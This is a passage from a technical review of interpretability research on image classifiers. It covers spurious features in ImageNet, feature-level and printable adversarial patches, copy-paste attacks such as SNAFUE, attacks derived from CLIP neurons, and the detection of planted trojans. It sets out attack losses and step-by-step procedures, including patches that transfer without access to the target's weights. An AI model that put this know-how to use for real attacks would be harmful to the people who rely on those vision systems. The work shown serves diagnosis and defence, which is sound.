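They used noise instead of blacking out regions because blacked-out regions are unlike anything in the training data, and that unfamiliarity could itself lower accuracy. To check that five images were enough to identify a feature, they had workers compare the images that activated it most and least strongly among the 65. For 152 of the 160 spurious features, most workers agreed that the heatmaps focused on the same thing.

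The workers judged 1,160 features in 232 classes and labelled 160 of them spurious. They found at least one spurious feature in 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", all five features were spurious. These proportions do not describe ImageNet as a whole, because Singla and Feizi picked classes with especially high or low accuracy. The method also detects only features that occupy some region of the image, so it may miss an association with, for example, a person's gender.

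An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 95.4% of the selected images of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Adding noise of strength 0.25 to any spurious region, such as the water, reduced accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while adding the same noise to any core region, such as the head, reduced it by at most 4.6 points. In 34 of the 93 classes, corrupting some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20 points more than corrupting some core feature did.

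Across the whole dataset, noise on spurious regions reduced the accuracy of four ordinary models about as much as noise on core regions did. Singla and Feizi concluded that the models don't distinguish between the two. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, who developed a rival method, were less persuaded because the experiment doesn't show whether any of the spurious features is enough to trigger a prediction. Their doubt seems fair. Noise anywhere in an image can disrupt an ordinary network, so a drop in accuracy shows that the network is sensitive to the region, but the network could still be misclassifying the image because the noise looks like something else.

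### Choosing which features to inspect

Five neurons per class may leave out much of what a model uses. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) found that an ordinary ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy fell from 74.0% to 58.5% when it used only the ten penultimate-layer features with the largest weights for each class. It still reached 55.2% using only the other features, so someone who inspected just the top ten would get a rather misleading picture of what the model uses.

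Their remedy was to keep the network's features and replace its last layer with one that uses very few of them. In the simpler case of predicting a number y from features X, the new weights β minimise

(1/2N)‖Xβ + β₀ − y‖² + λ[(1 − α)‖β‖₂²/2 + α‖β‖₁].

The first term is the prediction error over N examples. The last term, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer nonzero weights. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for 72.2% accuracy, a loss of under two points. The top ten features alone now gave 69.8%, and the rest gave 10.8%.

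To test whether people understood the result, Wong and colleagues showed workers five features that the model used for a class, without naming the class. The workers then chose which of three photographs the model would score highest for that class. They were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the ordinary one, compared with 33% for random guessing. Sparsity also helped explain individual mistakes, since setting a single feature to zero corrected over 30% of the sparse model's errors.

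A feature that matters for a minority of a class's images is easy to overlook when neurons are ranked by their average contribution. Feeders are visible in about 15% of ImageNet's training photographs of hummingbirds. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, looked for such minorities directly. Let φ(x) be the penultimate activations and w_k the weights for class k. The products ψ_k(x) = w_k ⊙ φ(x) add up to the class score, apart from a constant. Principal component analysis then finds the directions v_l along which these products vary most among the training images of the class. With ψ̄_k as the class average, each direction contributes

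α_l(x) = (sum of the entries of v_l) · ⟨ψ_k(x) − ψ̄_k, v_l⟩

to the score, and the score is the sum of these contributions plus a constant. A person can therefore look at one visual theme at a time and see exactly how much it adds.

Neuhaus and colleagues also set a stricter standard, calling a spurious feature harmful only if it triggers the class with no object present. For each of the 128 most variable directions in a class, they started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise α_l. They kept the ten directions whose images gave the highest confidence in the class. If an image shows a feeder and no bird, and the robust model still classifies it as "hummingbird", the feeder is probably a harmful feature. One researcher could judge a class in about 45 seconds and all 1,000 in about 13 hours. After a second person checked the resulting list, it contained 322 spurious features in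 233 classes.

An earlier search of all 1,000 classes used single neurons, as *Salient ImageNet* did, and found 630 features in 357 classes under looser criteria. It missed the bird feeder because the top neurons for "hummingbird" mostly responded to similar groups of images.

### Does the ordinary model use the same features?

Singla and colleagues concede that when the inspected model is not robust, the features Barlow finds may be attributes of the data rather than part of that model's representation. For example, finding a buckle neuron in a robust network shows only that the ordinary model tends to misclassify images without buckles. Barlow also explained the robust model's errors better. It searched for groups of images that contained at least a fifth of a class's errors and had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class average. Using single-split trees on images grouped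 by label, it found such a group for about 60% of classes in the ordinary model and at least 79% in the robust model. Part of the gap may be because the robust model makes more mistakes.

A sparse layer also changes the model, so it raises a milder version of the same problem. Wong and colleagues added a chain-link fence or water to photographs, which reliably made the sparse model answer "ballplayer" or "snorkel" but changed the original model's answer only in some cases. They got firmer numbers from a toxic-comment classifier that other researchers had trained to remove a bias against identity groups. Adding "christianity" to a toxic comment made the sparse version call it non-toxic 74.4% of the time, compared with 62.2% for the original.

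The best evidence on images comes from Spurious ImageNet, a test set that Neuhaus and colleagues built. For each of 100 spurious features, it contains 75 real, unaltered photographs that show the feature without the object, such as feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars. The photographs come from a separate collection of 9 million, ranked by the robust model's α_l. The score is the AUC, here the probability that a model is more confident in the class for a photograph of the object than for a photograph of the spurious feature alone, averaged over the 100 classes. A model that ignored the spurious features should score close to 1.

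| Model | Training data | ImageNet accuracy | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| BEiT-L/16 | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 88.6% | 0.921 |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

The ordinary ConvNeXt-L trained only on ImageNet is therefore more confident about the photograph without the object in about one in five pairs. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the training set is the main cause. Models first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that includes some of the spurious features as separate classes, do better but are still affected. SpuFix, a correction derived from the robust model's features, also slightly improves most of the ordinary models, which suggests that they represent similar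 features.

But the robust model used to find these features does much worse than the others, so ordinary models appear to depend less on the features. The photographs were also selected to cause errors. Neuhaus and colleagues kept a photograph only if at least two of four classifiers, one robust and three ordinary, misclassified it, so at least one ordinary model had misclassified each photograph. The other ordinary models in the table were not used in the selection, so the result isn't circular, but it doesn't show how often a feature fails to transfer.

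A stricter check gives a rough lower bound. For each of several classes, Neuhaus and colleagues examined 625 highly ranked photographs that the robust model had assigned to the class. Between 77 and 179 per class lacked the object and also fooled all three ordinary models.

Even perfect transfer would show only that the features on the list are real. The list could still be incomplete, because robust training discourages a network from using features that small perturbations can destroy, and the relabelling experiment shows that ordinary networks can learn from such features. Most of these features are probably invisible to people, but a person might be able to name some of them, such as a fine fabric texture that a small perturbation could erase.

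One way around the problem is to optimise images against the model under examination, using a generator to keep them meaningful. *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) does this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It adjusts the inputs of a diffusion model until the vision-language model reports an object that a separate detector cannot find, then uses the generated images to retrieve real photographs that cause the same mistake. Its 380 object classes include the 100 from Spurious ImageNet.

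For comparison, Augustin and colleagues also searched with text queries that a language model wrote without taking account of the model under examination. These queries found 49% to 78% as many groups of failures as their main search, across the three models they examined. The comparison did not involve robust features, but it suggests that searching with a substitute for the examined model can miss many failures. Still, models shared many of the failures, and the photographs Augustin and colleagues found also misled seven other vision-language models.

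## How are feature-level patches made, and what do they reveal?

Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman used a generator to attack the model under examination before DASH did. In *One Thing to Fool Them All* (2021), they attacked with patches, which are small pictures inserted into a larger one. They presented a revised version at the NeurIPS conference in 2022 as *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, the source of the bee and traffic-light example. They mostly attacked a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Their patches had to fool it in almost any photograph and still work when printed.

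### The loss

The patches come from BigGAN, a GAN that can generate pictures of ImageNet's classes. The attacker leaves BigGAN's weights alone and adds a perturbation δ to the activations of one internal layer. The later layers turn the perturbed activations into a patch. The search looks for the δ that minimises

E[ −log C(y_target | a) + R(a) ], where a = A(x, δ, t, l).

C is the classifier under attack. The function A makes the patch from δ, applies a transformation t, and inserts the result into a source image x at position l. E is the average over random choices of x, t and l.

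Averaging over many photographs, positions and transformations makes the attack robust. The patch has to contain something that works in most of the photographs, rather than exploiting an accidental detail of one. The transformations include colour changes, blur, noise, rotation and changes of perspective, which imitate the effects of printing and photographing a patch. They also make it harder for the patch to depend on a fragile pattern of pixels.

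R(a) keeps the patch recognisable and disguised. Other networks again stand in for a human judge. If p is the patch alone, enlarged to the size of a normal image, then

R(a) = λ₁ L_D(p) + λ₂ H(C′(p)) + λ₃ log C′(y_target | p) + λ₄ TV(p),

where the λs are weights and the terms are:

- L_D(p), which is high when BigGAN's discriminator takes the patch for a fake. It pushes the patch towards realism.
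- H(C′(p)) = −Σₖ C′(k | p) log C′(k | p), the entropy of a second classifier's confidences over all classes k. It is 0 when C′ is certain of one class, 0.69 when C′ is split evenly between two, and 6.9 when it finds all 1,000 ImageNet classes equally likely. Lowering it makes the patch look like one definite thing.
- log C′(y_target | p), which falls as C′ becomes less confident that the patch shows the target class.
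- TV(p), the total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises speckle.

Without the third term, a realistic picture of the target would satisfy the other terms well. The third term requires the patch to look like some recognizable object other than the target, and the search determines which. Song and colleagues' attack on digits instead used an auxiliary classifier to keep each image in a class they had chosen beforehand.

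Casper and colleagues used a pair of robust ResNet-50s for C′ because the resulting patches seemed easier to interpret. These models are used only to assess how the patch looks, and the attack's success depends on C, the model under examination.

### Patches, regions and generalised patches

Three kinds of attack use the same loss. In a patch attack, the generator produces a square picture that covers 1/16 of the source image's area (a quarter of its width and height).

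In a region attack, the attacker replaces a square area of the activations in one generator layer, across all channels, with learned values. This area makes up 1/8 of the latent. The remaining layers then generate the whole image, so the new feature tends to blend into its surroundings. The feature also needn't stay square, because BigGAN's attention layers let one part of an image influence distant parts. However, the source image must come from the generator.

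A generalised patch can have any shape and can be placed anywhere in a real photograph. To make one, the attacker runs a region attack, measures how much each pixel changed, smooths the result, and keeps the tenth of the pixels that changed most. For both region attacks and generalised patches, the loss also penalises perceptual distance from the original picture, which uses a network's activations to measure how different two images look.

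Casper and colleagues also tried changing some channels across the whole picture, which mostly altered textures. This was easy for single images, but they had trouble finding changes that worked on any image. They instead used changes that worked on images from one source class, and even then they had to alter a quarter of the latent.

### How well the patches work

Pasting a small picture of the target class into an image has almost no effect on a classifier's confidence in that class. When Casper and colleagues used ordinary images of the target class as patches, the ResNet-50's mean confidence in the target was 0.0024. An equal split among the 1,000 classes would give 0.001. An effective patch must therefore contain something that influences the classifier much more strongly than an ordinary picture of the class does.

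In a digital test in the 2021 version, they made 200 feature-level patches and 200 pixel-space patches with random target classes. The pixel-space patches also started as generator outputs, but the search then changed their pixels directly and had no terms for realism or disguise. On average, the feature-level patches fooled the network more often and looked more like a definite object to C′. The resemblance to an object was expected, since the search had optimised for it. The higher fooling rate is more surprising, because extra constraints usually weaken an attack.

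In the revised version, Casper and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They compared seven variants, ranging from the full method to pixel-space patches, with 250 disguised patches for each. To measure how recognisable the patches were, they used the confidence of an Inception-v3 network that played no part in the search. Confidence was highest for patches from the full method and from the variant without the discriminator term. By this measure, the discriminator seems to have added little, and the generator and the robust classifiers may already have supplied most of the realism. But one classifier's confidence is only a rough guide to what people would see. Casper and colleagues' own impression was that the disguise terms generally helped.

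For the physical test, they generated 100 patches of each kind and printed the ten that produced the highest confidence in the target. They photographed each one beside nine household objects, including a banana, a toaster and a pair of sunglasses. The ResNet-50 classified every object correctly without a patch.

| Printed patches | Photographs | Mean confidence in target | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
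| Feature-level | 90 | 0.312 | 0.318 |
| Pixel-space | 90 | 0.474 | 0.423 |

A mean of 0.312 is high for a wrong answer that the attacker chose in advance. But the standard deviation is just as large, so some photographs fooled the network thoroughly and others hardly affected it. The pixel-space patches did better here, which reverses the digital result. Casper and colleagues didn't test whether the difference was statistically significant, because the same ten patches appeared beside every object and the 90 results were not independent. These were also the best ten patches out of a hundred, so the average patch would presumably do worse.

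Patches can also transfer to a model that wasn't used to make them. Casper and colleagues trained some patches against a group of seven other networks and tested them on the ResNet-50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction produced a mean target-class confidence above 0.1. An attacker can therefore use the method without access to the weights of the model under attack. A patch that transfers also probably points engineers to something several networks have in common.

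### A crane that passes for a pufferfish

One of the printed patches shows a crane (the bird). It made the network classify the image as "pufferfish" when placed beside a pair of sunglasses. When the patch filled the whole image, the network classified it as a crane.

On closer inspection, the crane's colours and markings somewhat resemble a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suggest that when the patch shrinks, the crane's distinguishing details fade but these colours and markings remain. If so, the patch exploits how the network treats size, and the disguise partly fails. They reply that the crane is still much more prominent than the fish, and that people can easily see a pufferfish once someone has mentioned one. Both points are fair, and the second also applies to diagnosis, since an engineer who knows the target class will find traces of it in almost any patch.

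### From a patch to a prediction

To examine a network, Casper and colleagues dropped the disguise terms, so that the patches could show whatever features most influence the network's output, including those that belong to the target class. Patches aimed at "barbershop" showed the stripes of a barber's pole, which is a sensible association, but patches aimed at "bikini" showed a particular type of skin, which is not.

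They acknowledge that feature visualisation could have found both associations. The bee example shows something that it may miss:

1. Restrict the source images to bees, choose "fly" as the target, and train a set of patches.
2. Look for a motif that several of them share. These patches showed coloured circles, which suggested a traffic light.
3. Paste photographs of real traffic lights into photographs of bees.
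4. Run the classifier on the results.

In one photograph, the network's answer went from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

The patch alone is weak evidence that traffic lights matter. The search adjusted the patch until the network output "fly", so its success doesn't show which feature caused that output. The cause might be the circles or a fine pattern that nobody noticed.

Nobody had optimised the photograph of the traffic light. It shared with the patch only what the words "traffic light" captured, so it could not have carried over a hidden pattern from the patch. If the description had been wrong, there would have been little reason to expect the network to answer "fly". The photograph therefore tested the description in a way that the patch could not. Not every guess passed. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023)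 reports that researchers on the earlier project also looked for something that would make the network mistake traffic lights for flies, but the examples they tried did not work.

### Why the source class matters

For comparison, Casper and colleagues generated images that maximise the network's score for "fly" or for "bee". They found only limited evidence of traffic lights in the fly images. Similarly, the images generated for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", although the patches had correctly suggested that adding a blue object to a picture of an Indian elephant would make the network classify it as an African elephant.

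Casper and colleagues think their patches may do better here because the search trains them on pictures of the source class. Suppose, for example, that a classifier gives a photograph of a bee a score of 10 for "bee" and 9 for "fly". Adding wings raises both scores by 4, so "bee" still wins. Adding a traffic light instead lowers "bee" by 3 and "fly" by 1, so "fly" wins by 8 to 7. An image generated to maximise the score for "fly" would contain wings and no traffic lights, whereas a patch trained on photographs of bees would contain a traffic light. This is because the patch's loss depends on how "fly" scores relative to the other classes.

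The experiment supports only the claim that a traffic light can change this network's prediction from "bee" to "fly". The network may associate traffic lights with flies, or the traffic light may work mainly by making the bee look less like a bee. An engineer can use the result to predict the network's mistakes without knowing which explanation is right, but someone looking for the cause in the training data would need to know.

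### What the method can miss

The published examples were heavily selected. Casper and colleagues tried about ten natural patches for each attack, then displayed the six images, out of 50 from the source class, on which the pasted object most increased the network's confidence in the target class. A reader can't tell from these six whether the traffic light fools the network on most photographs of bees or on about one in eight.

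Trying several natural patches also weakens the argument from prediction. If an object with no connection to the patch would fool the network 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of ten such objects succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A high success rate across many bees would be hard to attribute to luck, but a single striking image is less impressive when it is the best of several hundred combinations. Pasting in unrelated objects of the same size would show how often they fool the network by chance.

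Casper and colleagues had the clearest success when the source and target classes were already similar, such as bees and flies. A network is probably most likely to confuse similar classes anyway, and engineers would perhaps check those first.

A person also has to look at every set of patches and think of an object. If no object comes to mind, the patches may still fool the network, but there is no prediction to test. If the person thinks of the wrong object, the pasted photograph probably won't fool the network, and the true association will go unnoticed. Casper and colleagues' later work automated the choice of natural image, partly for this reason.

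The search is also limited to features that BigGAN can draw. A network might have a serious weakness for an object that BigGAN draws badly, and the search would not produce a recognisable patch of it. Casper and colleagues expected better generators to help. BigGAN dates from 2018, and the text-to-image models behind DiG-IN and DASH can draw a much wider range of things, so this limit is probably less severe now.

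Computing time was a smaller problem, since the whole project took fewer than 400 hours, mostly on graphics cards that were already old. But adding requirements such as disguise or printability made the search slower and less successful, and Casper and colleagues advise users of their code to always run several trials.

### Tuning the generator

An engineer needs many patches to see which features recur, but the original search produces one at a time and must start over for each. Casper, Li and colleagues therefore introduced a variant, RFLA-Gen (robust feature-level adversaries via a generator). It fine-tunes the generator's weights, instead of searching for a perturbation δ, until the generator's outputs tend to fool the classifier. Each random latent then gives another candidate patch with almost no extra computation.

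This makes it practical to generate many patches and discard most of them. In their comparison of methods, Casper and colleagues made 100 images with each method and kept the ten with the best loss. RFLA-Gen's patches looked different from those of the original search, although both methods start from the same idea. Having both sets is useful to an engineer because one may suggest an object that the other does not. The difference also shows that a patch's appearance depends partly on how the search was set up, and not only on the network being examined.

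*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun et al., 2024) describes a successor by Yun's group, RFLA-Gen2, which set a new record on a benchmark in which people try to find planted trojans. RFLA-Gen2 fine-tunes BigGAN with a term that keeps patches from resembling the target, then selects the most successful patches from several training runs.

Yun's group also compared the trojaned network with a benign one. Planting a trojan can have side effects. A network trained to answer "cicada" whenever a fork is present might also begin to confuse cicadas with spatulas, which look something like forks. RFLA-Gen2 looks for classes that the trojaned network newly confuses with the target. For triggers that are natural objects, it checks whether the network assigns the generated patch to one of those classes. The group used this method to correctly identify four triggers that the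 organisers had kept secret: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. However, the comparison requires a version of the network without the fault, which an engineer looking for an accidental fault will rarely have.

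## Can pasting one real image into another expose a false association?

The traffic light that made a network mistake a bee for a fly is an example of a copy-paste attack, in which inserting one natural image into another causes a misclassification. Anyone can repeat such an attack with a photo editor and describe the result in a sentence, but guessing which object to paste is hard. Before feature-level patches, researchers worked out what a neuron inside the network responded to, then looked among those things for one that didn't belong to the class the neuron supported.

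### Guesses from neurons

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped what GoogLeNet's hidden layers respond to. They recorded the activation vector at one random position in each of a million ImageNet photographs and arranged the vectors in two dimensions, with similar ones close together. They divided this map into a grid, averaged the vectors in each cell, and used feature visualisation to turn each average into a picture. They also estimated how strongly each cell supported each class.

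"Activation Atlas" compares a network's cells, which are pictures of the features it detects, for "grey whale" and "great white shark". One picture on the shark side looked partly like a baseball. The same detector seemed to respond to a ball's red stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's answer to "great white shark". With a larger ball, the answer became "baseball".

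Carter and colleagues then tried sets of ten patches on 1,000 training images of the class under attack. The network's label changed to the target class for about two in five images, or one in two when they could choose the best corner and size for the patch. Because a pasted object hides part of the picture, they compared each attack with a patch of random noise. They tested only one network, and they acknowledge that optimised patches work far more reliably.

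The name "copy-paste" comes from Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, who described neurons with logical formulas. Their network was a ResNet-18 trained to recognise scenes. For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of pixels with the highest activation across a collection of labelled images. They then searched for a combination of labels, joined by AND, OR and NOT, that marked the same pixels. One neuron came out as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". The score for a formula is

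IoU = (pixels that both the neuron and the formula mark) / (pixels that either marks).

The mean IoU was 0.059 with single labels and 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels, so even the longer formulas describe most neurons fairly loosely. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to at least some unrelated things.

The researchers designed each attack by looking at the neurons with the largest weights for a class and picking out a concept that seemed wrong for it. A neuron that supported "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the network's answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The same picture did not make three other networks trained on the same scenes answer "clean room". An edit that turned the water in a swimming hole blue transferred much better. Several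 of the networks answered "grotto", which suggests that the training photographs were at fault.

These attacks also depended on the size and position of the pasted object. The igloo worked in most positions unless it was very small, but a cradle pasted into a street to produce "fire escape" was less reliable. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) studies this dependence for synthetic patches by testing ten of them at three sizes on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, moving each patch two pixels at a time. Pasting a picture once reveals much less because it tests only one size and position.

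Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with ordinary phrases. Their method, MILAN, learns from descriptions that people wrote of the image regions that excite various neurons. For a new neuron with regions E, it chooses the description d that maximises

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

The second term, weighted by λ, penalises phrases that would suit almost any neuron. MILAN can generate phrases that aren't in any fixed list of labels, but *CoSy* (2024) points out that MILAN's dependence on a curated set of human descriptions limits its use on other tasks.

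Hernandez and colleagues searched a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet for neurons whose MILAN descriptions contained very dissimilar words. Deleting these neurons reduced accuracy less than deleting random ones. One neuron's description included words for both animals and vehicles. When the researchers pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the network classified the image as "amphibian". ImageNet uses that class for amphibious vehicles and has separate classes for frogs and salamanders. The researchers present "amphibian" as an animal class unrelated to the pasted object, but the network had misclassified one kind of vehicle as another, so the example is much weaker evidence of a false association than it appears.

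Mu and Andreas warn against treating a description of a neuron as causal proof that the network encodes a concept. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) separates methods for finding associations from methods for answering "what if" questions. A neuron's description is an association, and pasting the object into an image is a what-if test of it. But in all of this work, a person had to notice the odd concept, choose a picture and try it, so each project produced only a handful of attacks.

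### Automating the guess

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, removed the person from the search. Their method is called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. It uses feature-level patches to find real photographs that affect the network in a similar way. They examined a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and for each pair of source and target classes the procedure was:

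1. Train 30 synthetic patches to make photographs of the source class look like the target class to the network, and keep the ten most effective.
2. Pass these ten patches and a large collection of natural images through the network, and record the penultimate activations for each. These vectors are the embeddings.
3. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches to emphasise the features they have in common.
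4. Measure the cosine similarity between every natural image and every synthetic patch. This is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, so it ignores the vectors' lengths.
5. Discard any natural image for which the target class is among the network's ten most likely answers. Of the rest, take the 300 most similar to any of the synthetic patches.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions in 50 validation photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

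Casper and colleagues report a collection of 265,457 images, although the sources they list add up to 245,457. Testing every image on 50 photographs would take more than 12 million insertions per attack, while SNAFUE needs 15,000 for its last step. The natural images are embedded only once, so most of the computing time goes into training the synthetic patches.

The weighting in step 3 has two parts. The first concerns the features, which are the individual numbers in an embedding. If feature j has mean μⱼ and standard deviation sⱼ across the ten synthetic patches, its weight is

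wⱼ = max(1 − sⱼ/μⱼ, 0).

A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across the patches gets a weight of 0.75, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 gets a weight of zero because it varies too much from patch to patch.

The second part is meant to give more influence to the more effective patches. If patch i raises confidence in the target by δᵢ on average, its whole embedding is multiplied by

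hᵢ = (δᵢ − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min).

As written, this weighting has almost no effect, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on length. Multiplying a whole embedding by 0.3 or 0.9 leaves its similarity to every natural image unchanged. The weighting only affects the least effective patch, which drops out because its weight is zero.

### What SNAFUE found

Casper and colleagues define a patch's success rate as the proportion of photographs that the network assigns to the target class with the patch, minus the proportion it assigns to that class without it. For example, if the network labels 2 of 50 photographs of envelopes "carton" before a cat is pasted in and 30 of them afterwards, the success rate is 60% − 4% = 56%. The subtraction matters because many of the attacks involved classes that the network already confused.

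SNAFUE's developers first tried to reproduce earlier attacks on ImageNet networks. They knew of nine successful ones, three each from Carter and colleagues, Hernandez and colleagues, and the project behind the bee and the traffic light. SNAFUE found natural patches that worked for all nine pairs of classes. The patches usually showed features similar to those the earlier researchers had picked, along with some new ones. The attacks from Hernandez and colleagues had used only one source photograph each, so reproducing those three was less demanding.

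For a broader search, they attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes once toward each of the five classes the network most often confused it with, producing 5,000 attacks and 50,000 natural patches. They also tried 100 attacks between unrelated classes, with ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related classes as targets. They chose clothing because it usually appears with people, and a vehicle's vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian is dangerous.

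| | Similar classes | Clothing to traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural patches | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Patches at least 50% successful | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Attacks in which some patch fooled the network on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

Of the 5,000 best patches, one from each attack between similar classes, 963 (19.3%) were at least 50% successful. Casper and colleagues incorrectly give this percentage as 19.5%.

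The last row of the table is weak evidence. Each attack tried ten selected patches on 50 photographs, which gave it 500 chances to succeed at least once, often between classes that the network confuses anyway. The counts of patches that worked on at least half the photographs are more useful for diagnosis. These counts may be slightly lower on new photographs, since the same 50 validation images appear to have been used both to choose the patches and to score them.

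In attacks between clothing and traffic classes, the synthetic patches usually worked on more than half the source photographs, while the natural ones almost never did. The collection may have lacked the right objects, or the synthetic patches may have contained patterns not found in ordinary photographs.

### What the control shows

For comparison, Casper and colleagues cut patches from the centres of photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. These patches succeeded 10.4% of the time, against 6.9% for SNAFUE's, which at first seems a poor result for SNAFUE.

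But a network that answers "tricycle" when someone pastes a tricycle into a picture of a tandem has hardly made a mistake, because the picture now contains a tricycle. SNAFUE is supposed to exclude such patches. The control is best read as a rough measure of how strongly a legitimate cue can affect the network in this set-up. Images chosen because they did not look like the target were about two-thirds as likely to work as the control images, which is a large fraction.

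The control doesn't show how often an arbitrary photograph would have worked. Each patch covered about 15% of the picture, enough to hide much of the object in some photographs, and the network might then output the class it most often confuses with the source. The final screening also favors images that succeed by chance. When Casper and colleagues screened more natural images, the selected patches improved. They would have needed to screen 300 randomly chosen photographs for each attack to show how much of the 6.9% came from the synthetic patches' guidance. Testing a patch of noise, like the one Carter and colleagues used, would have measured the effect of covering the object.

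This weakens the claim that the search finds false associations efficiently. It weakens the individual findings less, because arbitrary photographs would rarely have so much in common. For example, most of the ten patches for "envelope" show cats, which is evidence that cats matter.

### Biased data or a confused representation?

The cats made the network mistake envelopes for cartons, which Casper and colleagues attribute to bias in the dataset. They give the same explanation for an attack in which young children made the network mistake a tandem for a tricycle. If photographs of cartons often contain cats, the cat is a spurious feature that the network learned from them.

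They attribute other failures to the network's internal representation. Black and white birds made the network predict "killer whale", parallel lines made it predict "spatula", and red or orange cars made it predict "fiddler crab". Few photographs of killer whales are likely to contain black and white birds, so the network probably represents both by something like "black and white patches" and doesn't separate them well enough. Confusing the baseball with the shark's mouth looks like the same kind of mistake.

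The two cases need different repairs. Adding photographs of cartons without cats, or of cats with envelopes, should weaken a bias in the data. Cats can also be removed from photographs of cartons, but photographs of killer whales may contain no birds to remove. In that case, the network needs examples that force it to distinguish killer whales from birds.

Casper and colleagues seem to have sorted their examples by plausibility. Counting the cats in ImageNet's carton photographs would test the first explanation more directly. Comparing networks, as Mu and Andreas did, gives another clue, because a fault in the data should affect several networks trained on it, while an accident of training should affect only one. This isn't conclusive either, since similar networks may all be poor at separating birds from killer whales.

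### Where SNAFUE fails

Casper and colleagues describe five ways in which an attack can fail to teach anyone anything:

- The collection of natural images doesn't contain the feature that would fool the network.
- The collection contains the feature, but the search misses it.
- The patches resemble the target class and slip past the filter. In an attack meant to turn hippopotamuses into Indian elephants, the patches showed African elephants.
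- The patches have nothing obvious in common, as happened with damselflies and dragonflies.
- The patches have too much in common. For two breeds of brown dog, the redbone and the vizsla, the images shared brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, and nobody could tell which of these mattered.

The second failure may be common. Varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 made little difference to the final result, apparently because the patches were redundant. Using fewer patches reduces computation, but if they all exploit the same weakness, the search will probably miss others.

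A person still has to look at the ten images and name what they share. Casper and colleagues tried to automate this step by having a captioning model describe each image and asking ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries identified the cats and the children, but reduced the black and white birds to "birds" and the red cars to "vehicles, mainly cars", omitting the colours that seemed to matter. The summary for the parallel lines contained no common theme. Language models have improved a lot since 2022, so this step would probably work much better today.

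In a separate comparison of tools, SNAFUE was among the more useful methods for finding planted faults.

### Attacks from CLIP's neurons

SNAFUE looks for natural images that resemble a successful attack. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) returns to the older approach of interpreting the neurons first, but automates every step. This is possible because a direction in CLIP's shared space of images and text can be translated into words.

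Their CLIP model was a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them through a series of layers. Some of these layers contain neurons, and others, called attention layers, move information between patches. A neuron adds almost nothing directly to the output. Switching one off and measuring the change isn't very informative either, because many neurons carry the same information and later layers compensate for the loss. Gandelsman and colleagues therefore measured the contribution that travels from a neuron through the later attention layers to the output. They call this the second-order effect:

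φ(I) = Σ pᵢ(I) · aᵢ(I) · (P W w).

The sum runs over all patches i of the image I and all attention heads in later layers. The neuron's activation at patch i is pᵢ, and the head's attention to that patch is aᵢ. The vector w holds the neuron's output weights, W is the head's fixed matrix, and P projects the result into the space that images share with text. Only p and a depend on the image.

Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images, and that effect always pointed in roughly the same direction r. An algorithm can therefore describe a neuron by approximating r as a weighted sum of the text vectors for a few words or phrases, drawn for example from the 30,000 most common English words. One neuron's words included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet". Since this neuron responds to both boats and cars, a boat in an image might make CLIP more likely to classify the image as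 a car.

To attack a pair of classes, such as a cat that CLIP should call a dog, they proceeded as follows:

1. Subtract the text vector for "cat" from the one for "dog". The result, v, is the direction in which an image must move to change the answer.
2. Select the 100 neurons whose directions r align most closely with v, in either sense.
3. Score each word j by Σ γⱼ⟨v, r⟩ over these neurons, where γⱼ is the word's weight in the neuron's description. A high score means that the word should push images towards "dog". In their illustration, one such word is "elephant".
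4. Give the top 25 words to a language model, and ask for descriptions of scenes that contain a cat and some of these things but nothing related to dogs.
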